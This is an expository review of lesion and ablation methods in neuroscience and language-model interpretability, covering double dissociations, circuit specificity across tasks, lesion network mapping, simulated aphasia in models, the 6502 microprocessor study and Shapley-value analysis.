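Training an intact model can change its capacity for self-repair. For *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers trained an intact model further on the IOI task and repeatedly measured how well it made up for the loss of head 9.9, one of the heads that copy the name. Self-repair rose steadily and then changed abruptly. This is a preliminary result for a single head, but it suggests that the harm from an ablation depends on how long the network has been trained as well as on what the component does.

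### Why parts have to be removed together

If A and B can each supply the answer, the failure appears only when both are gone, as it did with the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. For damage *D*, the signature of this is

$$D(A,B) > D(A) + D(B)$$

In the example, the left side of the inequality is a complete failure and the right side is zero. Kousar and Zia found the same inequality when they removed groups of blocks from MambaVision.

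Whether two components overlap in this way can change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two attention heads in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, that help it use context to interpret ambiguous words. After 2,000 training steps, ablating both heads did much more damage to the representations in their layer than ablating either one alone. By the end of training, ablating one of them did nearly as much damage as ablating both. Testing each head alone would have underestimated that head's importance at the earlier stage but not at the later one.

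Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible as the number of components grows. Each component can be present or removed, so a system with *n* components has 2ⁿ versions. GPT-2-small has 144 attention heads, which makes about 2 × 10⁴³ versions. Testing only pairs is feasible, at 10,296 ablations, but would miss a function that any one of three heads can perform. There are 487,344 groups of three, and the number rises steeply for larger groups. Some researchers instead sample the combinations and average over them, as in estimates of Shapley values.

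Another way is to start by removing heads whose role is already known. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the three main heads that copy the name in the IOI task, then measures how much more each of the other 141 heads matters than before. Earlier researchers had documented eight of these as backups. The paper scores each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ablating heads singly in the intact model scored 0.60, and the conditional method scored 0.94. The conditional method needs only one extra ablation per head, but the experimenter has to know which heads to remove first.

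Important components are easier to find when compensation is only partial. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head may still stand out even when self-repair hides much of its effect. This doesn't help when compensation is complete, or when a component was already near the threshold for inclusion.

A search for a large group of parts can make nearly every part in it look essential. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal gives a language model a chosen type of impairment. In the 50 sets with more than one head, removing any one head alone was not enough to cause the impairment. For 4,484 of the 4,600 heads across all 54 sets, keeping that head while removing the rest of its set undid the impairment. The search had discarded heads from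 each set one by one until discarding any more would have brought the impairment below its threshold, so, as the paper acknowledges, almost every head that remained was bound to be necessary. The result therefore doesn't show that nearly every head has an essential role in the impaired ability.

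## Do differences between tasks show what a part is for?

When an animal or a network does worse at a task after losing a part, that part may have been needed for that task in particular or for every task. Researchers test the damaged system on a second task to find out which.

### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, damage to a part impairs task A but not task B. This doesn't show that the part does something only A requires, because A may just be harder, so that damage anywhere would affect it first. Similarly, a tired person may fail at long division but still be able to count, even though tiredness hasn't shut down an area for division.

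A double dissociation adds a second result, in which damage to another part impairs B but not A. Difficulty alone can't explain both results. Suppose that the two tasks draw on the same resource, that A needs an amount *t*ₐ of it and B an amount *t*ᵦ, and that the two kinds of damage leave amounts *r* and *r′*. Then

$$t_B \le r < t_A \;\;\text{(only A fails)}, \qquad t_A \le r' < t_B \;\;\text{(only B fails)}$$

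If both tasks depended on a single resource, the first result would mean that A needs more of it than B, and the second would mean the opposite. The tasks must therefore depend on at least two things.

Many well-known findings are only half of a double dissociation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites evidence from people with aphasia that logical reasoning does not depend on language. To complete the double dissociation, researchers would also need patients who reason badly but speak normally.

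It can also be hard to tell whether the second half is present. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ablated neurons selective for Chinese or for English in 17 language models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. The paper adds the two differences together, finds the sum significantly positive in all 17, and concludes that ablation hurts the targeted language more in every model.

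The sum does not support that conclusion, because a difference in difficulty can also make it positive. If Chinese is twice as sensitive to damage as English, a large ablation might raise the loss by 6 on Chinese and 3 on English, and a smaller one by 2 and 1. If the researcher labelled the large ablation "Chinese" and the small one "English", the differences would be +3 and −1, and their sum would be +2. Both ablations raise the loss more on Chinese than on English, so there is no double dissociation.

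### Crossed deficits in a shared system

A genuine double dissociation shows that the two kinds of damage differ in more than severity, but not that each task has its own part. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* cites Plaut and Shallice, who found in 1993 that graded damage to small networks could produce crossed deficits even though the networks had no separate modules.

An invented system with two parts, X and Y, shows how this can happen. Both tasks use both parts, but to different degrees. If *x* and *y* are the outputs of the parts, each equal to 1 when the part is intact, the support for each task is

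$$A = 2x + y, \qquad B = x + 2y$$

and the system succeeds at a task if its support is at least 2.

| Damage | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, succeeds | 3, succeeds |
| X removed | 1, fails | 2, succeeds |
| Y removed | 2, succeeds | 1, fails |

A third of the support for A comes from Y, but an experimenter who recorded only successes and failures would find a perfect double dissociation and might conclude that X is for A and Y is for B. Measuring the support directly would show that removing either part weakens the support for both tasks. This is often possible in a language model, because the logits can show a weakened preference even when the answer stays the same.

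### When a second lesion undoes the first

Double dissociations can mislead even more when parts suppress each other. A cat that has lost the visual cortex on the left side of its brain may stop turning towards objects on its right. If a surgeon then removes the right superior colliculus, the cat can turn towards them again, even though the lost cortex has not grown back.

One explanation is that the two colliculi compete. Suppose each receives 2 units of input from the eyes and 2 from the visual cortex on its own side, and loses 2 while the other is active. If a colliculus's total is above 0, the animal turns towards the side opposite that colliculus.

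- **Intact brain.** Each colliculus has 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so the animal turns both ways.
- **Left cortex removed.** The left colliculus has 2 − 2 = 0, so the animal ignores objects on its right. The right colliculus has 4, because nothing suppresses it.
- **Right colliculus removed as well.** The left colliculus has 2, and the animal turns to the right again.

Removing only the right cortex would have the mirror-image effect. A researcher who compared the two cortical lesions would find a double dissociation, with the left cortex apparently needed for turning right and the right cortex for turning left. But the left colliculus can direct a right turn without the left cortex if the right colliculus is also removed. In this example the cortex is permissive, since it only keeps one colliculus from inhibiting the other.

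Researchers have reproduced such paradoxical effects in models of the brain's orienting systems. They concluded that neither single nor double dissociations reliably show what a structure does.

### Six tasks in five language models

Researchers who identify a language model's circuit for a task usually check that removing it reduces performance on that task, but they seldom check whether performance on other tasks falls as much. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani made this comparison for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and difficult science questions. They used five models, each with about 2 to 4 billion parameters.

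They looked for circuits at two scales. At the larger scale, the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. At the smaller scale, the units were individual neurons in the MLP blocks, and each model has at least 229,000 of them. They scored the units with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate how much patching each unit would change the answer, without patching the units one at a time.

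For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers kept the highest-scoring 10% of units. A unit belonged to the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of these selections. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. If *D*(*A*, *B*) is the accuracy that task *A* loses when they ablate the circuit of task *B*, the specificity gap of *A* is

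$$G_A = D(A, A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} D(A, B)$$

A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit harms performance on that task no more than ablating another task's circuit does. As a control, they ablated random units outside the circuit, matched to the circuit's units in number and type. They also repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

| Units and method | Damage beyond the random control (% of intact accuracy) | Gap with zeros (points) | Gap with means (points) | Share of an example's selection that the task circuit covers |
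|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 56 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Components, RelP | 11 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 49 | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 50 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

Ablating the component circuits found with EAP-IG did far more damage than ablating random components, so by the usual standard the circuits mattered for their tasks. But ablating them damaged the other tasks about as much. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred across examples were only a small part of those selected for any one example. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

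The overlap between circuits explains most of this. Overlap here is the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task have an overlap of only 0.23. Changing the discovery method therefore altered a circuit more than changing the task did.

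In the Gemma models, a gap near zero was almost inevitable. The selection for a typical example contained 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and a model that loses nearly all its MLP blocks would probably fail at any task. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also below 3 points in the other three models, whose circuits contained more attention heads.

Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six circuits shared in one Llama model. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever words the task required. This suggests that the shared components are general-purpose. They point out that reusing components across tasks could be useful to a model, so a lack of specificity need not mean that the search has failed.

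There were two exceptions. Components in the addition circuit but not in the comparison circuit seemed specialised. When they were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. On the IOI task, ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

A further experiment on one Gemma model, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, suggests why. Removing the features that recurred across IOI sentences left accuracy at 100%, but removing each sentence's own highest-scoring features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the ones that select the name differ from sentence to sentence, so keeping only what the examples had in common had removed the part that solves the task.

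### Specialised neurons in shared layers

Li and Subramani caution that larger models might behave differently. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains. For each task they wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "65 + 16 =" and "86 + 16 =". They estimated which neurons mattered most and replaced the activations of the top 0.1% with those from the partner prompt while the model did a different task.

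| Neurons important for | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain (%) | Accuracy lost in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is the pattern of a double dissociation, repeated across four domains. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. The model's own writing also changed: without the language neurons, it made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before, and without the physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences that reached wrong conclusions.

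Han and colleagues also found that the important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, although the neurons themselves mostly differed between domains. That would reconcile their results with the component circuits in the smaller models, because an MLP block contains neurons for many kinds of task, and zeroing the block harms performance on all of those tasks.

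Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which might make their neurons overlap even if the model did no reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of words but could not solve the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) likewise reports that in five models, the similarity between circuits depended mostly on whether the tasks were linguistic or arithmetic, and less on shared vocabulary or sentence structure.

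The separation is probably less complete than the table suggests. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two prompts of a pair, so the comparison leaves out neurons that respond the same way to both. Some tasks within a domain are also very similar. Three of the eight language tasks test forms of agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "these men" and "this man", and very likely use many of the same neurons.

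### Do different disorders give the same brain map?

Neuroscientists are having a similar argument about lesion network mapping. Researchers use this method to try to explain why people with damage in different parts of the brain can have the same symptom. They mark the location of each lesion, then use a connectome (a map of brain connections) from healthy people to find which areas that location is normally connected to. If most of the lesion locations connect to the same areas, those areas may belong to a network behind the symptom.

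Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that more than 200 papers and at least seven clinical trials have used the method since 2015. In January 2026, van den Heuvel and colleagues argued that it yields much the same map for every condition. A simplified version of the calculation shows how this could happen. Let *C* be the table of connection strengths in the healthy connectome and let ℓ mark which areas a patient's lesion covers. The average map for *n* patients is

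$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C\,\ell_i = C\,\bar{\ell}$$

If the lesions are widely scattered, the average lesion $\bar{\ell}$ is nearly even across the brain. Each area's value in the map then depends mainly on how well connected the area is to the rest of the brain, which doesn't vary with the patients' symptoms.

Siddiqi and Fox, who use the method, reply that they knew about this overlap and correct for it by testing whether a map differs from those of other conditions. They reanalysed their data and found the maps were specific. Van den Heuvel does not accept that more testing can fix a method that draws every network from a single connectome. Askham also quotes researchers who take a middle position. Váša thinks the critics raised real concerns but didn't show that the maps contain no information about the condition. Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critical paper, says the maps are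 more alike than researchers might have expected, and that the shared pattern may be interesting in itself.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, try to repair the method. They move each lesion to a random place in the brain, keeping its size and shape, and recompute the map. They repeat this ten thousand times to estimate how much overlap to expect in each area by chance, so a well-connected area has to meet a higher standard than a poorly connected one. The map for 40 people with visual deficits still contained the visual cortex, and the map for 43 people with amnesia still contained the hippocampus. No area passed the test for 100 lesions drawn from a mixture of ten conditions, as expected if the test works. No area passed for migraine either, but the migraine data covered only 11 lesions, so the test may have missed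 a real network.

The researchers also directly compared two related conditions, being unaware that one can't move a limb and being unaware that one can't see. They estimated what the maps for the two conditions have in common and subtracted it. What remained was mainly in the motor system for the first condition and in the visual system for the second. Subtracting a shared component is bound to make two maps less alike, so the evidence comes from where the remaining differences are. They are where one would expect, but the study is a preprint and needs independent confirmation.

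Maps of brain disorders and circuits in language models can both look convincing even when the parts they identify have a general role. Well-connected brain areas appear in the maps of many disorders, just as MLP blocks appear in the circuits of many tasks. In both fields, a comparison with random damage is not enough to show that a map or circuit is specific to one disorder or task. Li and Subramani's component circuits passed that comparison but were still almost equally important for every task.

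The two cases differ in where the overlap comes from. In lesion network mapping, researchers infer a network from lesions that lie outside it. They pass all the lesions through the same connectome, so the similarity between networks could come entirely from the calculation. Li and Subramani ablated the circuits themselves and saw accuracy fall on other tasks. Their discovery methods influence which components they find, but the fall in accuracy is a measured effect of ablating those components.

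### The search for a language network

In humans, a set of areas called the language network responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues looked for an equivalent in 18 language models by selecting the units whose activations differed most reliably between these two kinds of text. Ablating these units impaired language more than ablating the same number of other units did. The selected units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did.

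The same approach was less successful for other abilities. When AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated units selected for demanding mental tasks, mathematical reasoning suffered in some models but not others, and the results for units linked to reasoning about other people's thoughts were similarly mixed. In an article from EPFL, a Swiss university, the researchers compare losing the language units to a stroke that severely impairs language and leaves everything else intact. AlKhamissi also asks there whether a model that processes images could still recognise objects or do mathematics without those units. Such a comparison is needed to show that the loss is specific to language.

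Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, offer another explanation. A few outlier neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the selection included such neurons, setting them to zero would impair language along with everything else. Random units would be a poor control, because a random selection would probably contain fewer outliers.

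The objection has two parts, and they are not equally strong. Hanna and colleagues suggest that comparing activations tends to pick out outliers because their values are so large. But *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, which follows AlKhamissi and colleagues' procedure, selects units by a *t* statistic. This divides the difference between two averages by a measure of its uncertainty:

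$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here *a* is the size of a unit's activation, *s* is its standard deviation and *n* is the number of texts of each kind. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 20 and leaves *t* unchanged, so a unit isn't selected just because its activations are large.

An outlier could still be among the selected units for another reason, and zeroing it could then do general damage. Hanna and colleagues raise this possibility but do not show that it happened. Mean ablation or a random control matched for overall performance would be a better test. The objection applies less to Han and colleagues' language neurons, since removing them barely affected tasks in other domains.

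Hanna and colleagues compared five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five that also need reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they found a circuit of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when they replaced everything else with activations from a partner prompt.

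If the models had a single language network, the circuits for the five formal tasks should overlap heavily. Their median overlap was 0.15, hardly more than the 0.11 between formal and other tasks. Every circuit contained all the MLP blocks, much as in Li and Subramani's study.

A second measure separated the two groups of tasks more clearly. The researchers kept only the circuit for one task and ran the model on another. Circuits for formal tasks typically preserved 11% of the model's performance on other formal tasks, but circuits from one group preserved only 1% or 5% of performance on the other group's tasks, depending on the direction. All these percentages are low, so no circuit came close to performing another circuit's task. Still, when the researchers grouped the tasks by how well each circuit performed them, the formal tasks formed their own group. The separation was clearer with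 circuits made of whole components or neurons than with circuits made of connections.

In the multilingual study of brain activity described earlier, Cui, Sun and colleagues found a partial separation between languages. The model predicted listeners' brain activity less accurately after weights specific to the language they were hearing were removed than after weights specific to another language were removed. But the English and French lesions each affected predictions for both English and French listeners more than for Chinese listeners, so these weights were not exclusive to one language.

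### Language models with aphasia

Aphasia provides some of the oldest dissociations in neuropsychology. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak haltingly in short, simplified sentences, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense, and have trouble understanding others. Several research groups have tried to produce similar impairments in language models.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) uses a model whose MLP blocks are divided into 64 smaller networks, called experts, eight of which process each token. The researchers set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much this lowered accuracy on each of many grammatical tests. They used the results to choose what to lesion. They also compared the model with one that has ordinary MLP blocks but the same depth and training text. They report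 impairments that match clinical types of aphasia.

*Artificial Aphasias* sets a stricter standard by comparing symptoms one by one instead of looking for the nearest type. In it, Roll, Kries and colleagues lesioned five models with about a billion parameters. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. The models then answered 20 prompts from a test for aphasia. Another language model checked these answers, and 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia, for symptoms such as unclear meaning or simplified sentences.

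At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after lesions to attention blocks and 59.4% after lesions to MLP blocks. MLP lesions led more often to vague meaning and drifting off topic, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and the sounds of words. This crossed pattern appeared in all three model families, but the difference in any single symptom was at most a few percentage points.

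Lesions in early layers caused more problems with grammar and meaning, while lesions in later middle layers caused more problems with fluency and word sounds. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing parts of a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the difference between attention and MLP blocks reappeared only when the researchers damaged several layers together.

Roll, Kries and colleagues confirm that some lesions make a model resemble one human aphasia type more than another. But the models differed greatly from patients in how many symptoms they had and which symptoms occurred together, so matching each lesion to its nearest type leaves out most of these differences. The researchers conclude that human aphasia types probably reflect how the human brain is organised, rather than what any damaged language system would show. They also warn that zeroing weights can create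 off-distribution states, so they treat each lesion as a stress test rather than a direct view of what the component normally does.

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* matches models to individual patients instead of types. For 55.8% of the patients, the researchers found a lesion that closely reproduced the patient's naming errors, even after averaging out the random choice of units. They could vary three settings of the lesion to find each match. So damaged models can make errors in proportions similar to those of patients, but a good match doesn't show which part of the brain, if any, the lesioned part resembles.

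### Stroke lesions as an outside reference

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues try to make that link. They began with people who had aphasia after a stroke on the left side of the brain, with usable data on picture naming from 214 people and on a broader language test from 184. For each of 24 brain regions, they fitted a linear model that takes the kinds of errors a person makes, such as saying "goat" for another animal or producing a word that sounds wrong, and predicts how much of the region is damaged.

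They then disturbed the layers of a 13-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, gave it the same naming and sentence-completion tasks, and sorted its errors into the same categories. They used the models fitted on patients to predict a brain lesion from these errors. They compared the predicted lesion with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar, and with the lesions of five patients chosen at random. The predicted lesion matched that of the similar patients better than chance in 67% of the naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions.

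The predicted lesion depends only on the language model's errors, not on the position of the disturbed layer, and the researchers also chose the five patients by their errors. If people with similar errors tend to have similar lesions, the predicted lesion should match the patients' lesions for almost any source of human-like errors, including an actor imitating a patient. The result therefore shows that many of the model's error profiles fall within the human range, but it is not evidence that a layer has the same function as a brain region.

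Fridriksson and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and write that such alignment doesn't imply that brains and models use the same mechanisms. But they also hope that human lesions can serve as a standard for deciding which components of a model matter. For that, disturbances in different layers would have to produce different human patterns of errors, consistently across models and when the overall damage is equal.

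## How do lesion methods perform on systems whose workings are known?

Nobody knows for certain what each part of a brain or a large language model does, so it is hard to tell whether a lesion study has reached the right answer. Some researchers therefore test lesion methods on systems whose workings are already known. They can also remove any part of a simulated chip or a small neural network exactly, so poor access can't explain a wrong conclusion.

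### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

The MOS 6502 processor ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Engineers photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, accurately enough to simulate it running games. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) disabled the simulated transistors one at a time and recorded which of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall still started.

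| Games that no longer started | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call the finding that a transistor is specific to one game "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that have nothing to do with any particular game. The usual logic of lesion studies would lead to that finding if removing a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong. If removing another stopped only Space Invaders, the two results would make a perfect double dissociation.

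Suppose a transistor helps carry a digit when the chip adds two numbers, and of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong has to carry a digit before it draws its first picture. Disabling the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong. If the experimenter had also tested a fourth game that carries a digit before its first picture, the transistor would no longer look specific to Donkey Kong.

Most of the assumptions behind a lesion study hold for this simulated chip. The simulation is deterministic, each lesion directly alters one transistor, and the chip can't reorganise. The inference still fails, because nothing in the chip corresponds to "playing Donkey Kong", the function the experimenter named.

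However, Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor by forcing it to stay on rather than removing it, so it may have passed false signals to the rest of the chip. Li and Janson would call this spoofing, and holding the transistors off instead might have given different counts. The test was also coarse, because a game counted as working if the chip drew its first frame, without anyone playing it.

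Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum, because a failure would then point to that operation. They accept that removing a larger part, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they don't think locating a function amounts to understanding it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the same point with an imaginary neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the few that have trouble only with video and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that video needs the card, but she still doesn't know how the card works.

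### Is a processor a fair stand-in for a brain?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between brains and processors "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains have far more redundancy than processors, and their connections change as they learn. He also says that in the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a processor can run any number of programs on the same hardware.

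SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) argues that because the 6502 is a general-purpose machine, an experimenter should test how lesions affect its general abilities, not a particular game. The post also argues that damage to a particular brain region very often causes a specific loss, which would be surprising if brains worked like the 6502. One reader adds that if a computer were simulating a neural network, losing a transistor could affect every simulated neuron, so it would be more like deleting a gene from all of a brain's neurons than like removing one neuron.

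Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, writes that chips and brains also differ in how damage affects them, since losing a transistor tends to either crash a program or leave it running, while losing neurons tends to alter behaviour subtly. In an experiment he describes, researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons whose activity followed a young zebrafish's swimming. The effects varied widely, and after one lesion the fish swam more often. Part of this contrast between chips and brains comes from how Jonas and Kording measured success, since testing whether a game starts can't detect subtle changes.

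Jonas and Kording agree that researchers should be cautious about generalising from processors to brains. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains, where the idea that each area has its own function is only a rough approximation. Michael Lewicki told Communications of the ACM that brains and chips are "not really comparable", but he accepts that more data alone would not reveal how a circuit works.

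The critics are probably right that a specific deficit is better evidence of function in a brain than in this chip, because brain areas are more specialised than transistors. But researchers need evidence other than lesion results to establish that specialisation, since the chip's lesion results look specific too. One of the objections does not apply to artificial neural networks, because what a network has learned is in its weights rather than in a separate program.

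### A network with 19 neurons

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays Space Invaders. Its input is 12 numbers that summarise two frames of the game, and its output is one of six actions. They set the connections with an algorithm that mimics evolution by keeping and altering the networks that scored best. The final network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

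The researchers first removed each neuron and each connection, one at a time, by setting the relevant connections to zero. Each lesioned network played 16 games in each of 512 trials. The network could not learn during the experiment.

Removing either of two input neurons, numbered −1 and −9, did serious damage. Removing most of the others had little effect, and removing neuron 4 or neuron −5 raised the score. The most damaging connection to remove was a loop from neuron 0 to itself. Yet removing neuron 0, which also removes the loop and the neuron's ten other connections, did no harm.

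The activity of the neurons explains this. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input neuron −4 excites it, and it inhibits itself through the loop. Without the loop, neuron −4 drives neuron 0 so strongly that the network keeps choosing to do nothing. Without the connection from −4, neuron 0 stays quiet whether or not it has the loop. Cutting that connection therefore undoes the damage from cutting the loop. This paradoxical effect is like the one in the cats that could turn again after a second lesion.

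A researcher who removed connections one at a time would find that the loop is important but not that the connection from −4 makes it necessary.

### The Shapley value

Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value to capture such interactions. It comes from game theory, where it was designed to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. In a network, it measures how much the score changes on average when the experimenter adds a unit to different combinations of the other units.

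An invented system, modelled on the circuit around neuron 0, shows how this works. It has two units, an inhibiting loop (*L*) and an exciting input (*E*).

| Units present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| *L* only | 10 |
| *E* only | 2 |
| Both | 10 |

Removing *L* from the intact system costs 8 points, and removing *E* costs nothing. To calculate the Shapley values, start with neither unit and add them one at a time, in both possible orders:

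| Order | Change from adding *L* | Change from adding *E* |
|---|---|---|
| *L*, then *E* | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| *E*, then *L* | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | −4 |

The negative value shows that *E* can do harm, which removing *E* from the intact system did not show. Shapley values also reveal redundant units. If either of two units is enough for a score of 10 and the system scores 0 with neither, removing one does not change the score, but each has a Shapley value of 5.

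For *n* units, the Shapley value of unit *i* is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\right]$$

where *R* runs through all the orders in which the experimenter could add the units, *S*ᵢ(*R*) is the set of units that come before *i* in that order, and *v* is the score with only a given set of units present. Units that play interchangeable roles get equal values, and a unit that never changes the score gets zero. The values add up to the difference between the intact system's score and its score with every unit removed.

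Even 19 neurons can be lesioned in an enormous number of orders, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections, which gave around 70,000 different combinations of lesions. They tested all the single lesions but only some of the multiple lesions.

By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron, although removing it alone had done nothing. Among the connections, the loop had a large positive value and the connection from −4 to 0 a large negative one. Neurons 4 and −5, which had seemed harmful when removed one at a time, no longer stood out.

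Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activities. The lesions that changed the correlations most also tended to lower the score most, but the Shapley values showed no such relationship. Two measurements can therefore agree because both rely on single lesions, which may give a researcher too much confidence.

The Shapley value doesn't show what a unit computes. The researchers had to examine the neurons' activity to learn that the damaged network was selecting the option to do nothing. The method also adds units in random order, so on average half of the other units are missing when a given one is added. Many of the scores therefore come from networks in states that they would never reach in normal play.

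The study also had no independent list of correct answers, because evolution, not the researchers, had produced the network. The mechanism they found strongly supports the values for the two connections. The reason for neuron 0's high value is less clear, because removing that neuron removes both the loop and the harmful input.

### Real strokes and invented functions

Researchers can test lesion methods by simulating deficits whose cause they know. They take scans of real strokes, decide which part of the brain an imaginary function depends on, and work out which patients would have lost that function. They then run a standard analysis on the scans and simulated deficits to see whether it finds the part they chose.

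According to *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, the most popular technique is still to divide brain scans into small cubes called voxels and test each one. The statistical test compares how often a voxel is damaged in patients with and without the deficit. This method treats damage to each voxel as independent of damage to the others, but strokes follow blood vessels and so tend to damage the same voxels together.

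Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, explain how this can point to the wrong place. Suppose that damage to any part of area A causes a deficit and that area B is irrelevant. Thirty patients have the deficit. Ten have damage to the front of A, ten to the middle and ten to the back, but because of the way the vessels run, all thirty also have damage to B. Thirty patients without the deficit have damage to neither area. The table shows what a test of each location would find:

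| Location | Damaged in patients with the deficit | Damaged in patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Front of A | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Middle of A | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Back of A | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| B | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

B has the strongest association with the deficit but plays no part in causing it. Adding more patients with the same kinds of stroke would only make the wrong result more statistically significant, and another laboratory that repeated the study would get the same result.

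To measure this bias, Mah and colleagues used scans of 581 stroke patients. They chose one voxel, labelled patients as impaired if the stroke had damaged it, and ran the standard analysis. They measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the region the analysis identified, and repeated this for 90,469 voxels. Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018) point out in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* that the errors followed the territories of the brain's main arteries, although the analysis had no information about blood vessels.

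Mah and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which a deficit usually followed damage to at least a fifth of either of two areas linked to visuospatial neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. One area was in the parietal lobe and the other in the frontal lobe. The analysis placed the critical region mostly outside both areas, with its centre in the temporal lobe.

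Some researchers try to remove the bias by correcting for the total size of each patient's lesion. Simulations have given conflicting results on whether this helps. Xu and colleagues argue that it can't work in general, because the total size doesn't show which voxels the stroke destroyed together. The correction also penalises places that mostly large strokes reach, such as the borders between arterial territories. Xu and colleagues cite a simulation study with an average error of 11.5 millimetres, which they consider enough to place a function in the wrong lobe.

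### Which methods found the right areas?

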